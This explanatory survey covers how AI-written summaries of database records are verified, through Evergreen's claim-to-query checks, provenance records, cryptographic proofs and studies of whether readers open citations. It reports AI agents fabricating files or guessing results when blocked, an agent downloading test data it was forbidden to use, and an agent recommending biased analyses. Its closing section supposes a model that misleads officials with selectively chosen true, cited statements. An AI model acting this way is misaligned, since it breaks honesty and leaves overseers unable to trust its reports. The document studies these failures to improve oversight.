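Many claims in a summary concern hundreds of rows, and a person or model that tries to read them all will easily lose count. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ClaimDB* that checking by reading fails when the evidence comes from millions of records, so the checker has to write programs instead. More than half of the 30 language models they tested on such claims scored below 55%, and the models were poor at indicating when the data could neither support nor refute a claim.

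If each claim is written as a query, the database can do the counting. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) describes a system that works this way and shows the SQL behind every verdict. The system judged 94.3% of the claims in a standard test correctly, compared with 88.7% for the previous best system. But ordinary SQL can't decide whether a restaurant review complains about the service, and summaries of text contain many claims that depend on such judgments.

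### From summary to query

Evergreen adds semantic operators, so a model reads the texts and the database does the rest. Lee and colleagues, from Brown University and the data company Snowflake, published it in April 2026. They designed it to check the summaries that Snowflake's AI_AGG function writes from many rows. According to Snowflake's *Smarter AI Queries* (2026), customers run its AI functions daily on hundreds of millions of rows, too many to check by hand.

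Evergreen first has a model split each sentence of the summary into claims. The model then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the restaurant. In a talk, Lee and colleagues used a summary of reviews of a pub chain as an example. Evergreen accepted the claim that some customers wait more than 20 minutes for attention, citing one review. It also accepted the claim that "multiple reviewers" mention a sewer smell, citing two. It rejected the claim that reviewers frequently call the fish and chips the best in town.

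To reach each verdict, a model translates the claim into a query made from a small set of operations. Suppose that the regulator's Inspections table had no result column, only the inspectors' written notes. The claim "at least two inspections failed in 2025" could then become:

```python
inspections
  .filter(col("year").eq(2025))
  .map(prompt("Do the {notes} describe a failed inspection?", bool).alias("failed"))
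  .aggregate([count_if(col("failed")).alias("failures")])
  .check(col("failures") >= 2)
```

The filter keeps i1 to i4. The map step has a model read the notes of each remaining row and answer yes or no. The last two lines count the yeses and compare the count with 2, without using a model.

A query like this has the steps that a freely written summary lacks, so formal provenance applies again. But the provenance is exact only relative to the model's labels. If the model misreads the notes of i3 as describing a failure, the database will count a failure that never happened, even though it runs the query correctly.

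### Claim types and the rows they cite

Lee and colleagues studied claims from Snowflake's customers and found that most fit a few logical forms. In the table, $\varphi(t)$ means that row $t$ meets the condition, here that the inspection failed, and $G$ is a group of rows, here the inspections of one site. All the examples concern 2025, and the last column assumes that Evergreen reads the rows in order and labels them correctly:

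| Type | Form | Example | Verdict | Rows cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some | $\exists t : \varphi(t)$ | Some inspection failed | true | i1 |
| All | $\forall t : \varphi(t)$ | Every inspection failed | false | i3 |
| Count | $\exists_{\geq k}\, t : \varphi(t)$ | At least two inspections failed | true | i1, i2 |
| Proportion | $\exists_{> \rho}\, t : \varphi(t)$ | More than half of the inspections failed | true | i1, i2, i4 |
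| Rank | $\text{rank}(G, \varphi) = r$ | Ashford had the most failures | true | i1, i2, i3, i4 |
| Nested | $\forall G\, \exists_{\geq k}\, t \in G : \varphi(t)$ | Every inspected site failed at least once | false | i3 |

"None" claims belong with "all", because "no inspection failed" means that every inspection did not fail.

The citations follow from Grädel and Tannen's rules, in which "some" is a sum and "all" is a product. Those rules do not cover counts directly, so Lee and colleagues extended them. For "at least $k$", they take every set $W$ of $k$ rows from the table $R$, multiply the values of its rows, and add up the products:

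$$\sum_{W \subseteq R,\ |W| = k}\ \prod_{t \in W} \pi(\varphi(t))$$

The value $\pi(\varphi(t))$ is the row's own variable if the row meets the condition and 0 if it does not. Four inspections make six pairs. The three pairs that include i3, Bexley's pass, become 0, which leaves

i1·i2 + i1·i4 + i2·i4

Each term alone proves that at least two inspections failed. Evergreen returns only one term, normally the first it completes, so a citation of i1 and i2 doesn't show that only Ashford failed.

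"Exactly three failed" also requires that no other inspection did. The formula gains a factor for each row outside $W$, which stands for the fact that the row does not meet the condition. Of the four possible sets of three rows, only one gives a product that is not 0:

$$i1 \cdot i2 \cdot i4 \cdot \overline{i3}$$

The citation now includes all four rows, and Bexley's pass is part of the proof. These negative facts resemble the dual variables for absent facts, but each describes an existing row, so the citation covers only the stored inspections.

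Checking a claim about rank requires comparing the group with every other group. To show that Ashford had the most failures, Evergreen cites i1 and i2 for Ashford's two, i4 to show that Corby had only one, and the negative fact about i3 to show that Bexley had none. This improves on the previous example of a model tagging its own sentences, where the tag for Ashford listed only i1 and i2. But tied groups share a rank. When failures in both years are counted, Ashford and Corby have two each, so Evergreen would accept both "Ashford ranks first" and "Corby ranks first".

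Lee and colleagues describe the citations as minimal in all cases, meaning that they contain no redundant facts, but this isn't quite right when a count falls short of the number claimed. In a table of only four inspections, "every inspection failed" and "at least four inspections failed" mean the same thing, and both are false here. The rule for "all" cites i3 alone, while the rule for counts cites every row that Evergreen has read, including failures, which don't help refute the claim. On a table of 1,600 reviews, the list of citations could be very long.

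A citation can also leave out something the reader needs. The reader can't verify "more than half" from the three cited failures without knowing that there were four inspections in total. The citations also cover only rows that passed the filter. If a model does the filtering and wrongly discards a relevant row, that row won't be cited, just as lineage could not contain the row that a stray condition had removed.

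### Early stopping and samples

Each row a model reads costs money, so Evergreen is designed to read as few as possible. It can stop at the first matching row for a "some" claim and at the first counterexample for an "all" claim. For "at least two", it stops after two matches, or once too few unread rows remain to reach two. Stopping early does not weaken the verdict, because the unread rows could not change it.

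Evergreen can sort the rows so that the most likely matches come first, which lets it stop sooner. A model suggests a search phrase and some keywords, and the system ranks the rows by how well they match. As a result, the cited reviews will tend to be those that most resemble the claim, not typical ones.

To check a claim such as "most reviews are positive", Evergreen shuffles the rows and estimates the proportion from a random sample, because finding a few matches early doesn't help confirm such a claim. After each row it updates an interval that should contain the true proportion, and it stops when the interval is enough to decide the claim. For "at least 10%", that happens when the whole interval is either at or above 10% or below it.

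An ordinary 95% confidence interval would not be safe here. It is valid for one sample size chosen in advance, and looking again after every row gives it many chances to be wrong. Evergreen uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $[L_s, U_s]$, one for each sample size $s$, that satisfies

$$\Pr(\exists s \geq 1 : \mu \notin [L_s, U_s]) \leq \alpha$$

where $\mu$ is the true proportion. The probability that any interval in the whole series misses the true value is at most $\alpha$, which Lee and colleagues set to 5%. The system can therefore look as often as it likes. If one query makes several estimates, they share the 5% between them. The guarantee covers bad luck in the sampling but not mistakes in the model's labels.

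No sample can show that a proportion is exactly 100%, so Evergreen accepts an "all" or "none" claim once the lower end of the interval for the proportion reaches 95%. For example, it may accept the claim that "the reviews do not mention any vegan options" for a restaurant with 1,609 reviews even if up to 80 of them do mention vegan options, provided that none of those reviews is in the sample.

It would have to read at least about 60 reviews to get that far. If 16 of the 1,609 reviews mentioned vegan options, a random sample of 60 would miss all 16 slightly more than half the time. If only one did, the sample would miss it 96% of the time, although one such review is enough to make the claim false.

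The citation for a sampled verdict lists only the rows in the sample, but it looks the same as a full proof. Readers can tell the difference only by comparing the number of cited rows with the size of the table, so the display should state both numbers, as in "none of the 60 reviews checked, out of 1,609".

The wording of a claim can determine whether it gets a full check. Evergreen plans its checks on the assumption that claims are usually true. For "some reviewers mention vegan options", it looks for a match and rejects the claim only after reading the whole table without finding one. For "no reviewers mention vegan options", it takes a sample. Rejecting the first claim means the same as accepting the second, but only the rejection is based on every row.

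Evergreen also allows a relative error of 5% when it estimates a count, so the claim "exactly 1,000 customers complained" can pass when the true number is 960. None of this would affect the regulator's four inspections, because the system processes rows in batches of 32 and would read all four.

### A test on 16 claims

Lee and colleagues tested Evergreen on three sets of Yelp restaurant reviews. Two sets each covered a single restaurant, and the third covered 62 McDonald's branches in Missouri. Each set had between 1,600 and 1,813 reviews, too many to fit into the prompts of the models they used. Llama 3.3 70B wrote summaries through AI_AGG. The researchers took some of their 16 test claims from these summaries and wrote the others themselves. Half of the claims were true and half were false.

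They compared Evergreen with two simpler methods. One put as many reviews as would fit into a single prompt and asked the model for a verdict. The other was an agent that could search the reviews repeatedly. The table gives F1 scores for detecting false claims, where 1.00 means that a method caught every false claim and rejected no true one. Citation precision is the share of cited facts that matched the reference labels, and filter recall is the share of relevant rows that the model's filtering kept:

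| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, search agent | F1, Evergreen | Citation precision | Filter recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not tested | not tested | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | not tested | not tested | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
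| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | not tested | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The single-prompt method failed on the claim "some reviewers enjoy the restaurant's chicken salad" because the review that proved it was among those that didn't fit in the prompt. The search agent had trouble with rankings because it had no reliable way to list all 62 branches. Evergreen's weaker models also got rankings wrong when two branches were nearly tied, because a few mislabelled reviews could change the order.

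The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the test had only 16 claims. A method that is right 83% of the time would still get all 16 right about once in 20 tests. Haiku also beat the larger Sonnet, which suggests that chance plays a large part in these scores.

The reference labels came from models too, and no person read all the reviews. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro labelled every row, the majority label became the reference, and a version of Evergreen without its shortcuts computed the verdicts. Opus 4.6 therefore helped set the answers it was tested against. If all three models misread a review in the same way, Evergreen would agree with the reference and be marked correct.

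Translating the claims into queries was less of a problem. Lee and colleagues read all 16 queries themselves and found them correct. That is much better than text-to-SQL systems do on hard benchmarks, probably because each claim concerned a single table and the query language has only a few operations. Sixteen queries are too few to establish an error rate, and a larger evaluation remains to be done.

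A later version of the test has 32 claims and adds conversations between companies and their customers. Three models that were not being tested voted on the labels, which matched a human reader's judgment on 98% of 104 sampled decisions. On this version, Evergreen with Opus 4.6 scored 0.94, and its citation precision was also 0.94. It caught all 16 false claims but rejected two true ones, so 0.94 is a better guide to its ability than 1.00.

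### One false witness

In the first test, five of the six models misjudged the claim that some reviewers enjoyed a restaurant's bacon fries. No review supported the claim, but the weaker models accepted one that praised bacon and fries separately. One such mistake is enough to reverse the verdict on a "some" claim.

The risk of a false match grows with the number of rows. Suppose a model wrongly reports a match in one of every thousand irrelevant reviews, and its mistakes are independent. Over 1,603 reviews, the chance of at least one false match is about 80%. If anything, sorting makes this worse, since it puts the most confusing reviews first. The same error rate would barely affect a claim about what most reviewers think.

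"All" and "none" claims have the opposite weakness, since one false counterexample is enough to reject them. Haiku judged the claim about vegan options correctly from a sample of reviews. When the researchers made it read every review, it found a counterexample that wasn't there and gave the wrong verdict. Reading less helped only by luck, since a sample can just as easily miss a real counterexample.

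A false witness is easier to detect than an overlooked one. The verdict on the bacon fries depends on one cited review, and anyone who reads it will see the mistake. When a model overlooks a real witness, the evidence for its verdict is a list of over a thousand reviews that supposedly do not match, and a reader has to search that list to find the error.

Citation precision hides this difference because Lee and colleagues pool the cited facts from all claims. The one fact that reversed a verdict counts no more than each of the hundreds cited for a single "none" claim, so Haiku could get the bacon fries claim wrong and still score 0.96. Missing rows do not lower the score. Llama 4 Scout's filters lost 44% of the relevant reviews, yet 94% of the facts it cited were correct.

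### Choosing a number for "common"

Words like "common", "frequently" and "most" in a summary must be turned into numbers in a query. In Lee and colleagues' examples, "common" and "frequently" both mean at least 10%. The researchers chose the thresholds in their test and gave them to every method, so the scores do not show how well a model would choose thresholds on its own.

People and models often use such words differently. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that people used "most" mainly for proportions of 91% to 100%, whereas one group of models used it mainly for 51% to 60%. Three of the regulator's four inspections in 2025 failed, so "Most inspections failed" is true if "most" means more than half, but many readers may expect a figure well above 75%.

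People's use of "many" depends on more than the number of objects. In *VAQUUM* (2025), 203 people rated how accurately sentences with words such as "few" and "many" described pictures. Ratings for "many" rose with the number of objects, but the correlation was only 0.38, so no single threshold is likely to match how people use the word.

Someone also has to choose which reviews the percentage is based on. One of the 16 claims was that common criticisms of a restaurant included its cash-only policy. Evergreen first selected the reviews that contained a criticism, then checked whether at least 10% of those mentioned the policy. The percentage would be lower if it were based on all reviews. Printing "at least 10% of critical reviews" next to the verdict would let readers apply their own standard.

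The choice between "some" and "all" can be just as uncertain. Another claim was that a bar had over 200 varieties of whiskey. Lee and colleagues treated it as an "all" claim about the reviews that give a number, so a single review with a lower number would refute it. If it were a "some" claim, one review that agreed would be enough to support it. Both readings check only what reviewers wrote, and the bar's stock list would be better evidence.

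Evergreen can only label a claim true or false, which is awkward when the data don't cover the claim. For example, the regulator's table contains no inspections from 2023, so in standard logic "every inspection in 2023 failed" is true of it. The system in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) also has a label for insufficient evidence, which would suit this claim much better.

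### Errors in splitting

A model first has to split the summary into claims correctly. Suppose the summary says, "Only Ashford failed in 2025," which is false because Corby failed too. If the model reduces the sentence to "Ashford failed in 2025", Evergreen will accept that claim and correctly cite i1. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that even perfect checking of the parts can give a wrong verdict on the whole if the split was wrong.

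Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers tended to accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. For example, a checker could accept "Ashford and Bexley both failed" when the evidence shows only Ashford's failures.

If a system reports the share of claims that passed, splitting a summary into very small claims can raise its score. "Ashford is a site", "Ashford is in the North" and "Ashford had an inspection" are all true but tell the reader almost nothing. A summary with these three claims and one false one would score 75%. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites research that found this kind of inflation, and other work in which splitting helped weak checkers more than strong ones.

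Short claims may not need to be split. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking claims whole with checking them in parts, and found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller checkers. Checking in parts cost two to four times as much. Those claims had only two to four parts each, and the models are old. A long summary is different, because a single verdict on the whole text would not show the official which sentence to correct.

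Some sentences mislead even when they are split into claims correctly. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate category for evidence that supports a claim locally but no longer supports it once the reader knows the context. "Corby's fine rose from 300 to 500" passes every check, although it compares only two inspections. Checking the claims in a summary also cannot reveal what the summary omits.

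Evergreen's test does not measure splitting errors because it starts from finished claims. An official can look for these errors by comparing the list of claims with the original sentences, especially words such as "only", "because" and "except".

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) extracts claims before the summary is written, so the summary doesn't have to be split into claims afterward. A model takes the claims from the source documents, each with a word-for-word quotation. Software looks for the quotation in the document and drops the claim if there is no good match. The summary then uses the remaining claims. This guarantees that the quoted passage exists, but a model still has to judge whether it supports the claim. The method also suits facts that one passage can state, rather than facts such as "most inspections failed", which depend on many inspectors' notes.

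### Rules that the summary must satisfy

Databases have long used integrity constraints, rules that stop invalid data from entering a table, such as a negative fine. Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, propose similar rules for text that a model produces inside a query. The user declares the rule and the database enforces it:

```sql
ASSERT summary GROUNDED RETRY 1 ABORT ON FAIL
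```

GROUNDED means the source data must support the text. If the summary fails this check, the model tries once more, and a second failure cancels the query. The user could instead tell the database to skip the faulty row, or to continue with the faulty text and flag it.

The reliability of a grounding rule depends on the task. If the model is supposed to copy a passage, software can check that the passage occurs in the source, and this check is always right. The database can also enforce exact copying as the model writes, by blocking any word that departs from the source. For a summary, another model has to judge whether the text is consistent with the data. That judgement can be wrong, and measuring how often requires people to label examples from the same kind of data and query. The proposal describes a design and reports no experiments on how well the rules work.

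Evergreen describes its system as a step towards this design. The system would work well with a grounding rule, because the rule alone only passes or fails the summary, while Evergreen identifies the false claim and often the row that refutes it. If the model wrote that every 2025 inspection failed, the request to try again could include i3, the row that refutes the claim.

The proposal also has rules about what a text must include or leave out. The regulator could require every summary to mention any site that failed in more than one year, which would have kept Corby's 2024 failure in the summary. Such rules only prevent omissions that someone has anticipated.

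## What reviewers can check, and how well they do it

A list of the rows behind a figure is itself a claim. If an official reads that the North's 1,000 came from rows s1, i1 and i2, the value of that list depends on what produced it, whether anyone could have changed it since, and whether the official opens the links and notices any errors.

### Who writes the record

The database engine is the best source of a provenance record because it can compute the record while it runs the query. The model cannot alter a record that goes straight from the database to the official's screen, but if the software sends the record through the model, the model can drop a row, just as it can misreport a total.

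A record that the model writes itself is much weaker. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken tool or a mismatched source. The models typically guessed results, used a different source when they couldn't reach the right one, or fabricated local files. Prompting them not to do this helped only a little. A model that will make up a file can also make up a list of rows, so its record needs as much checking as its answer.

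A third party can also recompute the record by running the same query on the same data with separate software. This catches faults in the original engine as well as later changes to the record, but it requires access to the data and a computation with a definite result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of published claims about compressed models, uses language-model agents to fill in its table of claims. It also gives a hash of each source document. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes it. Readers can check each entry against its source, but because a model did the extraction, they cannot reproduce the run.

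A complete record helps only if a checker can find things in it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent that saves every query, result and version of its code in a structured form. They took 50 claims from its work on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and had GPT-5.6 Sol look for the altered ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the list of claims. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so without the record the model must have missed most of the altered claims.

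The same auditor did less well with the records of two other research systems, where the evidence was present but scattered. One report overstated a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six audits caught the error, because the relevant summary didn't include the true value and only pointed to the file that did.

### Keeping the data as they were

Suppose Ashford wins its appeal a week after the regulator publishes the figure of 1,000, and the regulator deletes i1. Anyone who reruns the query will get 600, and the link to i1 will be broken. The published figure was correct for the data at the time, but the official can no longer show this.

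The record therefore has to identify the version of the data that the query used, and the regulator has to keep that version. The regulator could save a copy of the tables with each published answer. For a large database, it would be more practical to keep every version of each row, with the dates between which that version was current. The record should also include the query text, since the old rows alone do not show how the database combined them.

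Keeping old versions also lets researchers undo a mistake. While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data it had been told not to use. An auditing agent traced the download to the round of work in which it happened. Queen and colleagues then restored the state from the end of the fifth round, blocked the download, and had DiscoveryAgent continue from there.

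### What cryptographic proofs establish

Someone with access to the stored record could still change it. Cryptography offers several defences, and each establishes something different.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this record and that nobody has changed it since. If the database signs its result, software can detect whether someone changed the 1,000 to 100 before it reached the official. The signature does not show that the database calculated the total correctly.

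A Merkle proof shows that a given row was in the database at a given time. The regulator hashes each row, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. With eight rows, this takes three rounds. If the regulator publishes the root at the end of 2025, it can later prove that row i1 was in the database by producing the row and three other hashes, one for each round. The reader combines them and checks that the result equals the published root. A proof for one row among a million needs 20 hashes.

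Merkle proofs for s1, i1 and i2 still don't show that there was no third failure in the North. A zero-knowledge proof of the query can, because it shows that the query was computed correctly without revealing the data. *PoneglyphDB* (2024) describes a system that turns the steps of an SQL query, such as joins, sorting and grouping, into equations and proves that they all hold. *VerfGraph* (2026) does this for graph databases. It guarantees that even a dishonest database owner has only a negligible chance of convincing a reader of a result that is inconsistent with the query and the committed data, which is the data whose fingerprint the owner has already fixed.

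Such a proof would assure the official that the North's total of 1,000 includes every failed inspection from 2025 in the committed tables, which lineage cannot do. However, the proof hides the rows that might have exposed a wrong query. The South's 800, from the query without a condition on the year, would have an equally valid proof, and the official would not see i5. An official who is allowed to see the rows should therefore have both the proof and the lineage.

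These proofs are becoming practical. *TruthTable* (Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) presents a database engine that produces them. According to Microsoft's web page about the engine, also titled *TruthTable*, it can produce proofs for 17 of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. With a million rows, it takes an average of 55 seconds to produce a proof and 32 milliseconds to check one.

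Similar proofs exist for language models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) can prove that a text is the output of a specified model, at about 86 tokens per minute for Gemma 3, a small open model. A reader can then confirm which model wrote a summary without rerunning the model, but the proof doesn't show whether the summary is true.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a commitment to the query, the answer and its proof on a ledger that nobody can rewrite, before anyone acts on the answer. An organisation could not then replace an embarrassing record after a decision went wrong. The paper states that its method does not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the specification.

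| Method | What it would establish for the regulator |
|---|---|
| Signature | The key holder approved this record, and nobody has changed it since |
| Merkle proof | Row i1 was in the database when the regulator published the root |
| Proof of a query | 1,000 is the result of this query on the committed tables |
| Proof of a model's output | This model wrote this text from this prompt |
| Ledger entry | This record existed before the regulator acted on it |

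### Rows that may be false

If an inspector typed 400 for a fine of 4,000, every method in the table would confirm the wrong total, because the proofs start from the stored rows and cannot check whether those rows match the events they describe.

More and more rows come from models that read documents and fill in tables. The lineage of these rows ends at the model's reading of a text, as it does for the inspectors' notes that Evergreen uses a model to label. An official therefore also needs a link from each row to the passage it came from.

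Megagon Labs' *Stage-Audit* describes a way to require such links when a model builds a table from Wikipedia. The model may use facts recalled from training to decide where to look, but it cannot add a row without citing the page and the section, table or infobox that supports it. A separate auditing model, which cannot edit the table, then looks for unsupported rows and for faults in the table as a whole. For example, a table of films that won the Oscar for Best Picture would be wrong if it left out a winner, even if every row were true.

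In a test on 45 tables, these rules raised the F1 score for finding the right source pages from 0.334 to 0.451. The score does not measure whether the rows were correct. Megagon Labs acknowledges that a row with a source link can still be wrong if the model misread the page or the page is incomplete.

*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) has the same limit on a far larger scale. It describes a database of about 5.5 million facts about plants and animals that a model extracted from texts. Each row has fields for a supporting quotation, the model version and the review status. Software confirmed that 90.12% of the quotations appear word for word in the source. One author checked a sample of 50 rows and accepted them all, but every row is still marked as awaiting review, and the paper says it does not establish that any individual row is correct.

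Using a second model to check the rows is promising because checking seems easier than extracting. In *DataRecycle* (2026), Doubao Seed 1.6 extracted the correct value from a text in 80.50% of cases, but judged 97.99% of records correctly when it audited values already extracted. The two tests used different cases, and researchers had planted many of the errors in the second, so natural errors may be harder to spot.

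### Six errors and what catches them

The table assumes that the database engine wrote the provenance, that the regulator kept the data, and that software checks every number in the answer:

| Error | Example | Who or what catches it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number | "The North was fined 1,200" | software | No cell in the result contains 1,200 |
| Wrong row | "The North was fined 500", linked to the South's total | a careful reader | The link opens a row labelled "South" |
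| Stale data | The answer still says 1,000 after the deletion of i1 | software | The tables have changed since the query ran |
| Data the user may not see | The total includes i1, which is secret | software | The clearance needed for i1 is higher than the user's |
| Tampered record | Someone changes i1 to 40 in the saved copy | software | The hash no longer matches |
| False source | The real fine was 4,000 | nothing | Every check agrees with the false entry |

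Each of the four automatic checks has a gap. Software that looks for digits will miss an invented claim written in words, such as "three times as much". A comparison of versions cannot detect data that is out of date but unchanged, as when an inspector has not yet entered last week's visit. Hashes and signatures protect a record only from the moment somebody creates them.

The permissions check is exact only for queries. A model's summary may depend on every row in the prompt, so the safe rule is to treat the summary as secret if any of those rows was secret, or to remove the secret rows before the model reads the prompt.

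If a source row is false, no check on the stored data will reveal it, though an official who happens to remember the fine might notice. Otherwise someone has to compare the row with evidence from outside the database, such as the penalty notice that the regulator sent to Ashford. Provenance helps by reducing the number of notices the official has to find from hundreds to two.

### Do people open the links?

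Readers have to open the link to catch the wrong row, and in everyday use few do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that about 18% of searches by a panel of Google users produced an AI-written overview, and that 1% of visits to result pages with an overview led to a click on a source cited in it.

People do not check an answer much more when asked to judge it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, but did not mention the references to them. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references.

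Links can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Each person who saw citations got either web pages relevant to the answer or pages the software picked at random from those for other people's questions.

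People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.77%), and hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. Some of them may have trusted the answer less before checking, since people who already doubt an answer are more likely to look.

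In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 adults, chosen to represent the US population, AI-written search results on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same whether the links were valid or invalid, including links that were broken or invented.

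A better display of sources may change how people use them, but perhaps not how many they rely on. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with a chatbot that displayed its sources in one of four ways. The design affected how they explored and read the sources, but the essays in all four groups cited an average of about 5.4 to 5.5 sources.

This is a reason for the regulator to have software do every check it can before an answer appears. Links to i1, i2 and s1 would probably make "the North was fined 500" more believable to someone who never opens them.

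### People who check analyses for a living

The people in these experiments had little to lose from a wrong answer. Specialists working on their own data behave very differently. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten scientists who study cells in tissue images as they used Claude Science, an AI agent that writes and runs analysis code. All ten looked at images to check its work. The researchers rated how closely the scientists inspected a result on 209 occasions, and the scientists carried on without looking at all on only eight of them. Being observed may have encouraged them to check.

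Their main difficulty was getting suitable evidence. Eight of the ten had trouble following what the agent was doing while it ran. None of the agent's 75 visualisations was interactive, and four scientists opened their data in a separate image viewer to see the actual cells. One of them got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. A link to source data is much less useful if it opens in a form the expert can't examine. Likewise, an official at the regulator might want to see all of Ashford's inspections, not just row i1.

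Hugie and colleagues recorded how people checked, but not how many errors they caught. Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, which Hugie and colleagues cite, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it agreed with their own initial mistake. Similarly, an official who already expects the North's fines to be low may accept 600 without checking it.

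Other tools have shown little effect on accuracy. The links in the basketball summaries saved readers time but didn't help them find more errors, and the people who tried BLIP only rated its passages. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) cites research finding that interactive tools for repairing generated SQL did not make users significantly more accurate or faster than editing the query by hand.

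Queen and colleagues report a much larger effect. They had an AI agent's research written up as a paper, inserted errors that misrepresented its results, and gave eight people an hour each to find them. Four people had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full record of the research and an auditing agent that could search it and answer questions:

| | Paper and code | With the record and the auditing agent |
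|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four reviewers who had neither the record nor the agent found one inserted error in total. The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but with four people in each group, its size is very uncertain. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the record from that of the agent, because each reviewer had both or neither. The earlier test with altered claims suggests that the agent needs the record. The reviewers probably needed the agent too, because the record of a long project is far too big to read in an hour.

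An auditing agent can also be wrong. When the agent reported a statistical error, one participant disputed it by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim. A less confident reviewer might have accepted it. Of the 33 problems reported with the agent's help, 19 did not match an inserted error, although some of these may have been real faults in the paper.

### A model that tries to mislead

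All these errors could be accidents. Now suppose that a model is trying to keep inspectors away from the North, while software checks that each of its statements has a correct link to the source rows. The model could write:

- "The only site that passed in 2025 was in the North."
- "Every recorded inspection in the South has ended in failure."

Both statements are true. The first describes Bexley's pass (i3), and the second describes Corby's two failures (i4 and i5). An official who opens every link will find nothing wrong, but won't learn that the North had two failures in 2025 while the South had one, or that the North had twice the fines.

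Accurate links prevent the model from inventing a fine or citing a row that does not exist, but the model can still choose which facts to report. If it also writes the queries, it can add a convenient condition, such as "fines above 450".

No study appears to have given a model a reason to mislead, required an accurate link for every statement, and measured how often reviewers noticed they were being misled. Research on related behaviour is also scarce. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 benchmarks related to deception by language models. All 50 test whether models state falsehoods, and nine test whether they leave out relevant facts. Only three touch on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis, and none focuses on them.

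One reason may be that people disagree about what counts as misleading. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which a person or a language model tried to change someone's answer to a question. The models made false statements in 51% of conversations and technically true but misleading ones in 37%. Misleading statements were associated with successful persuasion in one analysis but not in another. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category (kappa 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

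Language models are easy to mislead with true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that selecting and arranging true fragments of news got 12 of 14 models to accept unsupported rumours more than 65% of the time. A model used as an overseer could be misled in the same way.

The closest test with real data concerns the choice of analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, in about 5,000 runs. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. For each dataset, the agents had to estimate the same quantity from the same data, but some prompts called the hypothesis implausible and others told the agent to look for analyses that supported it. The share of runs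 that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most partisan prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most partisan prompt, compared with 21% of those with the most sceptical one. The rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it, because many of the partisan analyses were defensible. Anyone could trace such a result back to the data and reproduce it without learning that a different reasonable analysis gave the opposite answer. The agents were following instructions, so the experiment measures how far they can mislead, not how often models do so unprompted.

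It can happen without any instruction to deceive. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse product experiments. Staff wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended questionable methods such as removing the data from unfavourable days. The developers now audit finished sessions for this. They also say launch decisions should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment begins. A regulator could apply the same rule by deciding, before anyone sees the year's data, which figures every report must contain.

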